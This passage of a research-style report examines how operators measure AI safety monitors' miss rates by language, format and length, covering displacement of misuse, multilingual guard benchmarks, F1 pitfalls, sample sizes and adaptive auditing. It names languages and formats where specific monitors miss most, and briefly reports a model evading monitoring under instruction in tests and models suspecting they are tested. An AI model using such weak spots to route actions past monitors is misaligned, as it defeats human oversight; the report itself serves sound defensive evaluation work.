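Most of this research is about movement between places, the form of displacement in 28 of the 38 studies CREST counted. Changing language or format to avoid a monitor is closer to tactical displacement, where an offender commits the same crime by another method. CREST found only a few examples of tactical displacement. In two studies, burglars changed their methods after residents fitted better door security, and in another, pirates changed tactics when ships and ports increased their guard. The strongest findings in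 criminology are therefore about movement between places, the kind of displacement that least resembles an attack on a monitor.

The effort of switching also differs. Much crime is opportunistic, and offenders often come across their targets during their daily routines. To work in another neighbourhood, a burglar has to learn which houses are empty and who might be watching. A chatbot user can easily change the language of a request, but may not know which languages the monitor reads badly, and the model may be less helpful in them.

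Monitoring could also reduce misuse in formats the monitor reads poorly, an effect called diffusion. If an operator suspends an account after a flag in English, that user can't send anything in a rare format either, at least until they open another account. Other users may avoid rare formats because they overestimate how well the monitor reads them.

An operator should expect most people to move only partly to what is not watched, and a few determined, well-informed people to move almost completely. Even partial movement can change the best decision. In the earlier invented comparison of two engineering projects, improving Region D was the better choice once strategic attackers sent more than about 1.6% of bad items.

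Movement can also turn an improvement into a loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 bad items arrive in Region C, where the monitor misses 30%, and the operator halves that miss rate to 15%. If nobody moves, the number of misses falls from 30 to 15. If a fraction *d* of the items moves to Region D, with its 60% miss rate, the number of misses is

15(1 − *d*) + 60*d* = 15 + 45*d*.

Once more than a third of the items move, the monitor misses more than it did before the improvement. A well-informed strategic attacker would have been in Region D already, so this danger comes from people who change their approach only when the old one stops working. In policing, partial displacement usually leaves some benefit because the next street isn't much easier to rob, but in the invented example the next region is twice as easy to exploit as Region C was.

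The monitor's own flags are a poor way to detect such movement. For example, suppose the monitor flags 98 of 100 bad items in Region A. If 20 of the 100 move to Region D, it flags about 78 of the 80 that stay and 8 of the 20 that move, or 86 in total. Misses rise from 2 to nearly 14, but the operator sees flags fall by 12% and may conclude that there is less misuse.

Zou avoided this problem by using a satellite that worked equally well on monitored and unmonitored days. The nearest equivalent for an operator is to run a second check on a random sample from every region, including regions with few flags. The operator can then estimate the number of bad items in each region before and after a change to the monitor. If the total stays level while Region D's share rises, bad behaviour has probably moved there. If the total falls and Region D doesn't change, the improved monitor has probably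 deterred people.

### What AI models do when they may be watched

All of this evidence is about people and organizations. Anthropic has reported that recent Claude models sometimes comment that they suspect they are being tested. Astra was following an instruction when it evaded monitoring in the OpenAI tests mentioned earlier. Neither result shows a model choosing a language or format because a monitor reads it poorly.

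A direct experiment could borrow from the pollution research. Researchers would give an untrusted model tasks that it could complete equally well in two formats, with an opportunity to take an unauthorized action in either. In randomly chosen runs, they would tell the model that a monitor reads both formats. In the rest, they would tell it that the monitor reads only one. A model may make more mistakes in a rare format simply through lack of skill, but with random assignment those mistakes would appear equally in both groups.

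If the model took fewer unauthorized actions than before in the monitored format and more in the unmonitored one, it would resemble the terrorists who switched from hijacking to kidnapping. If it took fewer in the monitored format and about as many as before in the other, it would be more like the polluters. Finding no difference between the formats would be harder to interpret, because a model that suspected a test might behave well in both, whatever the researchers told it about the monitor.

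## Dividing inputs into regions and measuring a monitor in each

An operator has to define the regions before it can tell whether bad behaviour has moved from one to another. The invented example assumes four regions with known miss rates. A real operator has to draw the boundaries and test the monitor in each region, and a mistake in either step can hide the weakness the operator is looking for.

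### Drawing up the regions

The operator first lists the traits that a sender can vary and that might affect how well the monitor reads an item. Language is the obvious one. Others may include script, file format, encoding, length, subject, and whether the item is a user's request or a model's answer.

It then crosses the traits, giving each combination its own cell, because results for single traits can hide the effect of a combination. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) crossed language with country to study the errors of a system that checks factual claims against evidence it looks up. Error rates varied more by language than by country. They were generally lowest where the language belonged to the country, a pattern that can't be seen from either trait alone.

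*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a monitor for user requests whose developers used a similar grid to build its training set. They divided the subjects the monitor has to judge into 2,940 subcategories and crossed these with traits such as the form of the text and the level of detail. They could then see which cells had too few training examples and generate more.

Crossing attributes such as language, format and length soon produces more cells than anyone can test. Twenty languages, five formats and two lengths already make 200 cells. The operator can reduce the number by merging cells in which the monitor performs similarly. Similar scores on a handful of tests are poor evidence of this, since a few lucky results can make the monitor look strong in a cell where it is weak. It helps to also have a reason to expect similar performance. For example, two languages may share a script and have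 equally little training data, or the monitor may convert two formats to the same plain text before reading them.

A monitor's accuracy can depend more on whether it is reading a request or an answer than on the language. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in 13 language settings and reports its own monitor's results in each as F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect monitor. Across the settings, F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on the harder set of user requests, but only from 0.62 to 0.68 on models' answers, which the researchers had deliberately made borderline. An operator of this monitor could reasonably merge the 13 settings while keeping requests and answers separate. But all 13 are widely used languages, and the monitor had trained on requests from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't justify merging the languages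 in Region C.

Some items won't fit any region, such as a message that mixes two languages or a format nobody listed. They need a leftover class with its own tests and its own share of second checks. Without one, an unlisted format has no measured miss rate and can't appear in the worst-region score, however badly the monitor reads it. Software has to do the sorting, and when it can't identify an item's language with confidence, it should put the item in the leftover class instead of the closest matching region. If one kind of item becomes common there, the operator can give it its own region.

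### Regions that are too coarse or too fine

Region C in the invented example has a miss rate of 30%. Suppose it covers ten languages with equal numbers of bad items, and the monitor misses 20% of those items in eight languages and 70% in the other two. An attacker who writes in one of those two would evade the monitor more often than one in Region D, but the operator would report Region D's 60% as the worst-region miss rate and work on the wrong region.

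Very fine regions cause the opposite problem. If an operator spreads 1,000 bad test items evenly over 200 cells, each cell gets five. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is 5% everywhere. The chance of at least one miss in five tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, so about 45 cells will have a measured miss rate of 20% or more by luck. A cell with a true miss rate of 30% has a 17% chance of showing no misses.

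A sensible compromise is to start with fairly coarse regions and split one when its misses cluster in one part. The operator should then measure the new regions with fresh tests, because a split drawn around misses already observed will make one side look worse even if the monitor reads both sides equally well.

### Why an F1 score isn't a miss rate

Many published benchmarks of monitors report F1, often multiplied by 100. The formula is

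F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed),

where "caught" is the number of bad items the monitor flags. Very different monitors can have the same score. On a test with 100 bad and 100 harmless items, a monitor that misses 30 bad items and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.82. So does one that misses 5 and raises 36 false alarms. An attacker would much rather face the monitor that misses 30.

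The score also depends on the share of test items that are bad. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate gets 0.93 if half the items are bad, but 0.67 if a tenth are.

HaloGuard's results by language group, from its developers' own multilingual tests of the smaller version, illustrate the difference:

| Language group | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 89.8 |
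| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 86.4 |
| Arabic-script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 85.9 |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 66.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 66.6 |

The Southeast Asian F1 of 66.6 is low mainly because of false alarms, which stop nearly two thirds of harmless requests. That is bad for ordinary users but doesn't help an attacker. Inferring from the score that a third of bad items got through would overstate the true share by a factor of almost four.

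A monitor with a higher F1 can even have a higher miss rate. In the Southeast Asian group, the larger version of HaloGuard has a higher F1 than the smaller one (68.4 against 66.6) but also a higher miss rate (12.0% against 8.7%). An operator who upgraded to the larger version because of its higher F1 would have raised the worst-region miss rate.

The comparison with English depends on which English figure one uses. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the smaller version an English miss rate of 0.3% in its table of group results, lower than for any other group. In its text, the paper instead uses 9.5%, the miss rate on a separate collection of English benchmarks, and concludes that the monitor has a lower miss rate in every other group than in English. Miss rates for two regions are comparable only if the test items are equally difficult.

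### English and ten African languages

Researchers have tested few monitors in languages like those in Region C. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors in ten African languages. It started with questions designed to provoke harmful answers, from a collection by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for answering each question. Two other AI models then wrote a pair of conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages. The final test set had 2,449 items in English and 2,307 in the other languages combined.

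The monitors had to decide whether each conversation broke the rules. Their F1 scores were:

| Monitor (size in billions of parameters) | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
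| DynaGuard (8) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard (8) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight monitors did worse outside English, as did all seven general-purpose models tested as monitors. NeMoGuard's score of 1.4 is so low that it must have missed nearly all of the bad conversations.

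The middle of the range is harder to interpret. CultureGuard's F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0, but Abdullahi and colleagues found that it and PolyGuard missed a larger share of bad conversations in English than in any other language. The drop in F1 must therefore come from false alarms. If half the conversations were bad, as writing them in pairs suggests, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. CultureGuard may have flagged nearly everything, in which case an attacker would do better to write in English.

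The results for individual languages are less certain. When everything was translated, the reported error rates were 44% in Nyanja, 42% in Luganda, 32% in Zulu and 24% in Swahili, counting both misses and false alarms. The highest rates come from the smallest samples, 39 items in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, compared with 435 in Swahili. For a single monitor with 44% errors on 39 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 60%. Only about 20 of those 39 items are likely to be bad, so an estimate of the miss rate would be even less precise.

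The samples are small because the researchers discarded poor translations, leaving 39 of 144 items in Nyanja but all 435 in Swahili. A language that Google Translate handles badly therefore gets fewer tests, and some of those may still be faulty. The evidence of a real weakness is better for Ewe, which had 345 items with high translation scores and an error rate of 41% when the rules stayed in English. But an AI model assigned those scores, and no native Ewe speaker checked them.

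### Separating weak models from hard languages and hard prompts

A monitor may score low in a language because it is weak in every language, because that language is hard for every monitor, or because the test prompts are unusually hard. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. They studied whether models themselves refuse harmful requests, but the method could be used for monitors by counting flags instead of refusals.

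Their "candidates" were 16 models, most of them run at several levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts in each of ten languages ten times, for a total of 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 then graded the answers as safe or unsafe. The probability of a safe answer in the researchers' model is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The other symbols are:

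| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | how safe the model is in general |
| δ | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | how hard the prompt is in English |
| γ | how hard the language is for all models |
| τ | how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In an invented case with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the model answers safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%, because δ, γ and τ are zero there by definition. In another language with γ = 0.5, this falls to 82%. It falls to 73% if the model is also weaker than others in that language, with δ = −0.5, and to 50% if the prompt also has a τ of 1 there. A plain comparison would show only the drop from 88% to 50%, not how much of it came from the model and how much from the prompt.

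Different values of γ and τ can give identical predictions. Raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 changes no prediction, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether the language is hard or its prompts are. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose behaviour seemed to change least between languages, and held τ close to zero for them. They also assumed that most other values of τ are near zero unless the data clearly indicate otherwise.

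The results therefore depend on choosing good anchors, and the researchers tested their procedure for choosing them on simulated data. In the hardest simulation, half of the prompts became harder in other languages and none became easier. There, 60% of the chosen anchors had shifted, which is worse than choosing at random. When the simulated mixture of shifts resembled the one they estimated in their real data, 27% of the chosen anchors had shifted.

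Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts probably doesn't explain this gap, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed signs of it. GPT models more often had their highest rate of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese. An operator should therefore test English as carefully as other languages rather than assume it is the strongest region.

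Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least training data. Excluding the anchors, and after allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share in the other seven languages was between 17% and 27%. The effect of a language can thus vary considerably between prompts, so testing only a few prompts per language may give misleading results.

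The method can also predict results in a language nobody has tested. When the researchers hid all the answers in one language at a time, the fitted model ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while guesses based on past rates by language were no better than chance. But when they hid a whole family of models, looking up how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language worked slightly better than the fitted model (86.3% against 83.4%). A table of past results may therefore be enough for an operator testing a new monitor in familiar languages. An operator with only one monitor would also have to include earlier versions or public monitors, because the method compares many systems.

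### Translated and original tests

Many multilingual tests consist of translated English prompts, and a bad translation can make a harmful request harmless. Native speakers checked 945 of Zhang and colleagues' translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. In one of the worst, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it. If this prompt were used to test a monitor, letting it through would be wrongly counted as a miss. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Some well-translated prompts also gave odd results, for instance because they mentioned American institutions that mean little elsewhere.

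Translated tests can also overstate how well a monitor performs in a language. They tend to keep the English original's examples and phrasing, which makes them similar to the training data of a monitor that learned from translations. Someone writing naturally in their own language may produce text unlike both the training and the test data.

To avoid translation, Zhao and colleagues had AI models extract rules from local AI regulations and write the test items directly in each language. Existing monitors did much worse on these items than on PolyGuardPrompts, an older benchmark that is largely machine-translated. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.85 on the older benchmark's requests, 0.61 on the simplest new requests and 0.08 on more elaborate versions. It missed 96% of the elaborate versions. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.71 and then to 0.34. The larger drop, between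 the simple and elaborate versions, can't come from translation because neither set was translated.

The new test also applies different rules. A monitor trained on general categories of harm may fail to flag a breach of a local regulation because it was not given the rule. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each item, scored 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much translation matters. A better test would apply one set of rules to translated and original items of similar difficulty.

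Tests in a single language also contain errors. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent mistakes on English benchmarks and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. They decided the same for 77% of the apparent misses, including a request for a joke about men that the benchmark had labelled harmful. Correcting these labels cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But they judged the labels by HaloGuard's own rules and didn't review items where the monitor and the benchmark agreed, so the corrections mostly favoured the monitor. An operator can reduce this bias by having reviewers check a sample of all items without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

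### Mixed languages and long inputs

Fewer results have been published for traits other than language. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing monitors on an older set of 315 prompts that each mix languages, and F1 ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 0.56 on this set and 0.77 on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts each written in a single language. PolyGuard scored 0.81 on the mixed set and 0.78 on MultiJail. Good results in separate languages therefore don't guarantee good results when a message combines them. An operator should test mixed messages as a separate region, because a single overall score can't show which combinations a monitor handles badly.

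Inputs should also be divided by length, and the monitor measured in each range. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and longer inputs need extra software to divide or redirect them. That software becomes part of the monitor, but tests on short prompts don't measure its effect.

### What developers and platforms publish

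Developers sometimes divide results in other ways in their system cards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported testing its cybersecurity classifiers on several categories of harm. They reached the top of the scale, with too few misses to tell which category is weakest. Tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covered the model's own answers in seven languages and found minimal differences. All seven languages are widely used, so we can infer little about Region C from this result.

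The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure from the largest social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation and the size of their moderation staff for each official EU language. Their moderation systems judge posts rather than conversations with an AI model, but they are also less accurate in some languages than in others. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) marked the first round of reports in a standard format, which the largest platforms must publish twice a year.

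Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

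Headline accuracy figures, which give the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, are easy to misread when bad items are rare. If one post in 100 is bad, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall, the share of bad items caught, of 52%, which implies that it missed 48% of them. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content, but 99.96% recall for advertisements. A difference that large may reflect how YouTube calculated the figures as much as how well its systems work.

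Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content, so it used countries as a substitute. These regions are coarse. A figure for Belgium, for instance, combines Dutch, French and German, so a system could perform badly on German and still score well there.

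## Finding the worst region with a limited number of tests

An operator measures a region's miss rate by running bad items from that region through the monitor and counting the misses. Each item takes work to write, translate and check, so a few thousand items may have to cover every region. The weaknesses the operator can find depend on how it divides the items among regions.

### Test items sampled like traffic

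The obvious way to build a test set is to copy the traffic. With 1,000 bad items and the invented shares, Region A gets 800 and Region D gets 10. Suppose the monitor misses nothing in some region. If the true miss rate there is *m*, the probability of *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate still consistent with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

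*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Region | Test items | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.4% |
| B | 150 | 2.0% |
| C | 40 | 7.2% |
| D | 10 | 26% |

Even a perfect score would leave open the possibility that the monitor misses a quarter of the bad items in Region D.

The invented monitor would miss about 12 of the 40 items in Region C and 6 of the 10 in Region D, giving 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates of 17% to 47% and 26% to 88%. With that much overlap, the operator couldn't confidently say which region was worse.

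Sampling in proportion to traffic is reasonable for estimating an average, but comparing regions requires a different split. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* how to test whether an algorithm performs worse for one group than for another. They recommend Neyman allocation, which means sampling each group separately, in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For a miss rate *m* measured on bad items, the standard deviation is √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 0.46 in Region C and 0.49 in Region D, so the two should get almost equal sample sizes.

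With that division, 79 items give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 60% at the 5% significance level. If the operator samples in proportion to traffic, Region C gets four items for every one in Region D, and the same test takes about 128 items from the two regions. Because these regions make up only 5% of traffic, the whole test set would have to contain about 2,550 items.

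All 79 items must be bad. If one item in 1,000 in live traffic were bad, the operator would have to inspect about 79,000 items to find that many. The operator also needs a rough guess at the miss rates for the calculation, which Singh and colleagues suggest taking from an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

### One claim about fifty regions

To show that a region's miss rate is below 5%, the operator must test enough items that a monitor with a 5% miss rate would probably miss at least one. The chance that such a monitor misses none of *n* items is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. An operator who sees no misses in 59 items can claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 items with no misses.

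If a 59-item test allows no misses, a region with a true miss rate of 2% passes only 30% of the time. The operator can allow one miss in 93 items, or two in 124, without raising the 5% risk of a false claim, and the 2% region then passes 44% or 55% of the time, respectively. But the operator has to choose the rule before testing. If it plans for 59 items, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93, a region with a 5% miss rate gets two chances to pass, and the risk rises to 7.5%.

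Suppose there are 50 regions and the operator wants to claim that every one has a miss rate below 5%. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) solved the same problem for buyers of manufactured goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. He proved that a buyer can test each standard at the 5% level, accept the fabric only if it passes every test, and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a fabric that fails a standard.

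The operator doesn't need a stricter test in each region to claim that every region has a miss rate below 5%, even though running many tests usually increases the chance of a mistake. If the claim is false, at least one region has a miss rate of 5% or more, and that region passes its test at most 5% of the time. The operator makes the claim only if every region passes, so the other tests can only make a false claim less likely. The operator therefore needs 59 items in each region, or 2,950 across all 50 regions.

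Identifying which regions pass takes more items, because each weak region has its own chance of passing by luck. If all 50 had a miss rate of exactly 5%, tests with 59 items would wrongly pass 2.4 of them on average, and at least one 92% of the time. A Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the allowed risk by the number of tests. Each region must then pass at the 0.1% level, which takes 135 items without a miss, or 6,750 across the 50 regions.

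An operator can easily switch from one claim to the other by accident. Suppose it runs the 2,950 tests and 48 of the 50 regions pass. It can't claim that all 50 are below 5%, or even that the 48 are, because it chose those 48 after seeing the results.

Testing 2,950 items and allowing no misses would also fail good monitors too often. A monitor that misses one bad item in 1,000 in every region would pass only 5% of the time. With 260 items per region and up to seven misses allowed in each, the risk of a false claim stays at 5%, and a monitor with a 1% miss rate everywhere passes 78% of the time, but this takes 13,000 items. A cleverer way of combining the results probably wouldn't reduce that number much, since Berger showed that, under certain conditions, no other test in a broad class gives good products a better chance of passing than his rule does.

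### Bad luck that looks like a weak region

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of bad items in each of 50 regions, and the operator tests it on 20 bad items per region. The chance of five or more misses in a given region is 4.3%, but the chance that at least one region has that many is 1 − 0.957⁵⁰, or 89%. The operator would probably report a worst-region miss rate of 25% or more and try to fix a region that was no worse than the rest.

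The remedy is to use the first round to find the regions that look weakest, then measure them again with new items. If the operator ran 100 new items in the region that looked worst, a true miss rate of 10% would almost never produce 25 misses. The operator should retest several of the regions with the highest first-round miss rates, because the weakest region may not rank first, though it will probably be near the top. A region with a 30% miss rate has only a 3.5% chance of showing two or fewer misses in 20 tests, and two is the average for a region with a 10% miss rate.

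Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) turned this separation of searching and measuring into a formal test that doesn't require a list of regions, in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* They studied models that predict a person's risk of some event, such as death, and asked whether the predictions were off by more than a set tolerance for any group. They used one part of the data to train several models to predict where the errors would be. They then sorted the rest of the data from largest to smallest predicted error and added up the actual errors in that order. If a weak group exists, the running total should climb as that group's errors are added and then level off or fall. To decide whether the peak was higher than chance would produce, they compared it with simulations of a model whose errors stayed within the tolerance.

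An operator could do the same with a monitor's misses. When Feng and colleagues audited a model of mortality risk, their test had more than twice the power of existing methods to detect a problem. The test checks whether the model performs poorly for some group, which takes less data than identifying the group. Methods that can identify the group with guarantees typically need at least tens of thousands of observations.

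### The worst group above a minimum size

Without a list of regions, "the worst group" could be a single missed item. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this by defining worst-case performance as the highest average loss in any group that makes up at least a share α of the population. For a monitor, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so the average loss is the miss rate.

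If the miss rates are known, the calculation is simple: rank the items from the highest miss rate to the lowest, and average over the first α of them. Investors use the same measure, called conditional value-at-risk, to describe the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. In the invented example, if bad items follow the traffic, a minimum size of 5% takes in all of Regions C and D:

(0.01 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.30) / 0.05 = 36%.

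Other minimum sizes give very different answers:

| Minimum size | Miss rate in the worst group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.15% |
| 20% | 12.75% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 60% |

In practice the operator sees only whether the monitor missed each item, so it has to estimate how likely the monitor was to miss items of that kind. Li, Namkoong and Xia first use part of the data to train a model that predicts the loss from attributes such as language or length. They then apply this model to the rest of the data and average the predicted losses over the fraction α of items with the highest predictions. To correct for prediction errors, they add the average difference between actual and predicted losses in that group. Finally they swap the roles of the parts and average the results, so that all of the data contribute to the estimate.

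With the correction, the estimate is essentially the actual miss rate among the items the first stage ranked worst, so it will tend to be too low if the first stage ranks items badly. An operator who leaves out an important attribute, such as file format, could get a reassuring figure because of that omission alone.

A test on satellite images shows why the worst group can be worth estimating. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that classify land use, all about 60% accurate on images from 2013 and earlier. One model ranked best on average loss, but another, CLIP WiSE-FT, ranked best on the worst-group estimate. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33%.

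That test covered changes in the world, not an attacker who looks for small groups. In the invented example, an operator who chose a 5% minimum group size would report that 36% of bad items get through, but an attacker using Region D would get 60% through. Lowering the minimum to 1% corrects the figure but makes it hard to estimate, because with 1,000 items sampled in proportion to traffic, the estimate would rest on only 10.

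The operator can partly avoid this trade-off by changing the test set, because the minimum size is a share of the population sampled. If the operator draws equal numbers from the four regions, Region D makes up 25% of the test set, and even a 25% minimum gives 60%. This works only for weak groups that the operator already knows to sample heavily. It wouldn't reveal an unreadable format that makes up a small part of Region D.

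### Letting earlier results choose the next test

Checking 59 items in each of the 200 cells from the earlier example would take 11,800 tests. An operator can run fewer tests by starting with a few cells and using the results to decide which cells to test next.

*An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses Bayesian optimization to find the subgroup where a model performs worst. The method measures performance in a few subgroups and fits a statistical model that predicts performance in the others, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then measures the subgroup with the largest expected drop below the worst result so far, updates the statistical model and repeats. On census data divided by age, race, gender and relationship, the search found the worst subgroup after about 100 measurements, well before random or exhaustive search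 did.

A search like this relies on similar subgroups having similar results. If the monitor reads one format badly in several languages, tests in a few of them will point towards the rest. The search may find an isolated weakness only by chance, because results from similar subgroups don't help locate it. The search selects the region with the worst result, which may be partly due to chance, so the operator should measure that region again with new items.

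*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) describes the theory behind such searches and distinguishes two goals. A tester can fix the confidence they want and minimize the number of tests, or fix the number of tests and minimize the chance of choosing wrongly. For a fixed confidence, when the allowed chance of error δ is small, the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ), so cutting δ from 5% to 0.25% only about doubles it. The number of tests depends mostly on how hard the regions are to tell apart.

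Some published methods reduce the number of tests by more, but on a narrower task. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured the gap in a hate-speech classifier's performance between known groups of people. They took two models that fitted the results so far, one implying the largest possible gap and the other the smallest, and tested the classifier on comments where the two disagreed most. To get within 0.02 of the true gap, they needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group. On a commercial model that guessed people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

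The method assumes that the correct labels are already available, so it reduces only the number of queries to the classifier. For an operator testing its own monitor, writing and labelling the items usually takes more work than running the queries. Tools that also generate test cases may therefore save more work. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, describes an automated search that writes new cases based on earlier failures and groups the failures it finds by type. The share of failures in such a search isn't a miss rate, because the search concentrates on cases that are likely to fail.

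### Betting against the monitor

An operator who picks each test case after seeing the last result, and stops when the results look convincing, can't use ordinary significance tests. With enough looks at the data, an ordinary test will eventually give a significant result even when there is no real effect. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed tests that remain valid no matter how the operator chooses the cases or when they stop.

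Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the claim is that the monitor misses at most 10% of bad items in every region, and the auditor suspects a miss rate of 30% somewhere. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each catch multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1,

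so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses on average. When the claim is true, switching regions or stopping at a lucky moment therefore can't produce an expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can reject the claim as soon as it does.

In the invented example, this would typically take about six tests in Region D and 20 in Region C. It would also make the mistake described above less likely. There, 50 equally good regions had an 89% chance of including one that looked weak. An auditor who bet against those regions would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the 10% claim.

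The simple version works poorly if the auditor starts in a region where the monitor does well. If the monitor catches thirty attacks in a row, the stake falls to about 0.0005, and Region D would then take about 19 tests instead of six. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried spreading the stake over many possible starting points, so that some of it remains when the auditor finds a weak region. They also tried updating the suspected failure rate as results arrive. In their experiments, combining the two worked best.

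The first test of the method used 448 science questions and a simulated model that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 questions to prove it. An adaptive auditor, which had to locate the weakness from the results, needed more but did much better than one that sampled evenly from all the known groups. The second test was an audit of a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

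### What passing an audit does not prove

Zhou and colleagues also define when a system passes. The auditor first gets *m* tests to find a weakness. After that, a second stake grows when the groups the auditor keeps choosing perform well, and the system passes if this stake reaches 20. Passing is evidence that this search failed. It rules out a weak group only if the search would eventually have found one. In the experiments, systems with a real weakness often passed when the auditor used a fixed sampling plan, because the plan rarely found the weakness.

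The definition of a weakness also includes a minimum size, which was 5% of the population in the experiments. If the audit sampled inputs in the same proportions as traffic, Region C and Region D in the invented example would each be too small to count. Together they make up exactly 5%, with a combined miss rate of 36%. The claim that no group of that size has a miss rate above 40% would therefore be true, even though the monitor misses 60% of bad items in Region D. As with the worst-group estimate, the operator can give small regions more weight in the population it audits.

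Rejecting the claim shows that some group performs below the threshold, but not which group is worst or how badly it performs. An auditor who found misses in several regions would still need to test each one separately to estimate its miss rate.

The test cases may be unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues note that when an auditor generates cases instead of sampling real ones, the conclusion applies to the generated population. This matters for monitors because operators have few real bad items and must write most of their own. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the test cases were produced. A confidence interval covers only random variation from sampling within one set of cases, so a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't reduce the uncertainty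 that comes from how the cases were produced.

### Failures that testing has not found

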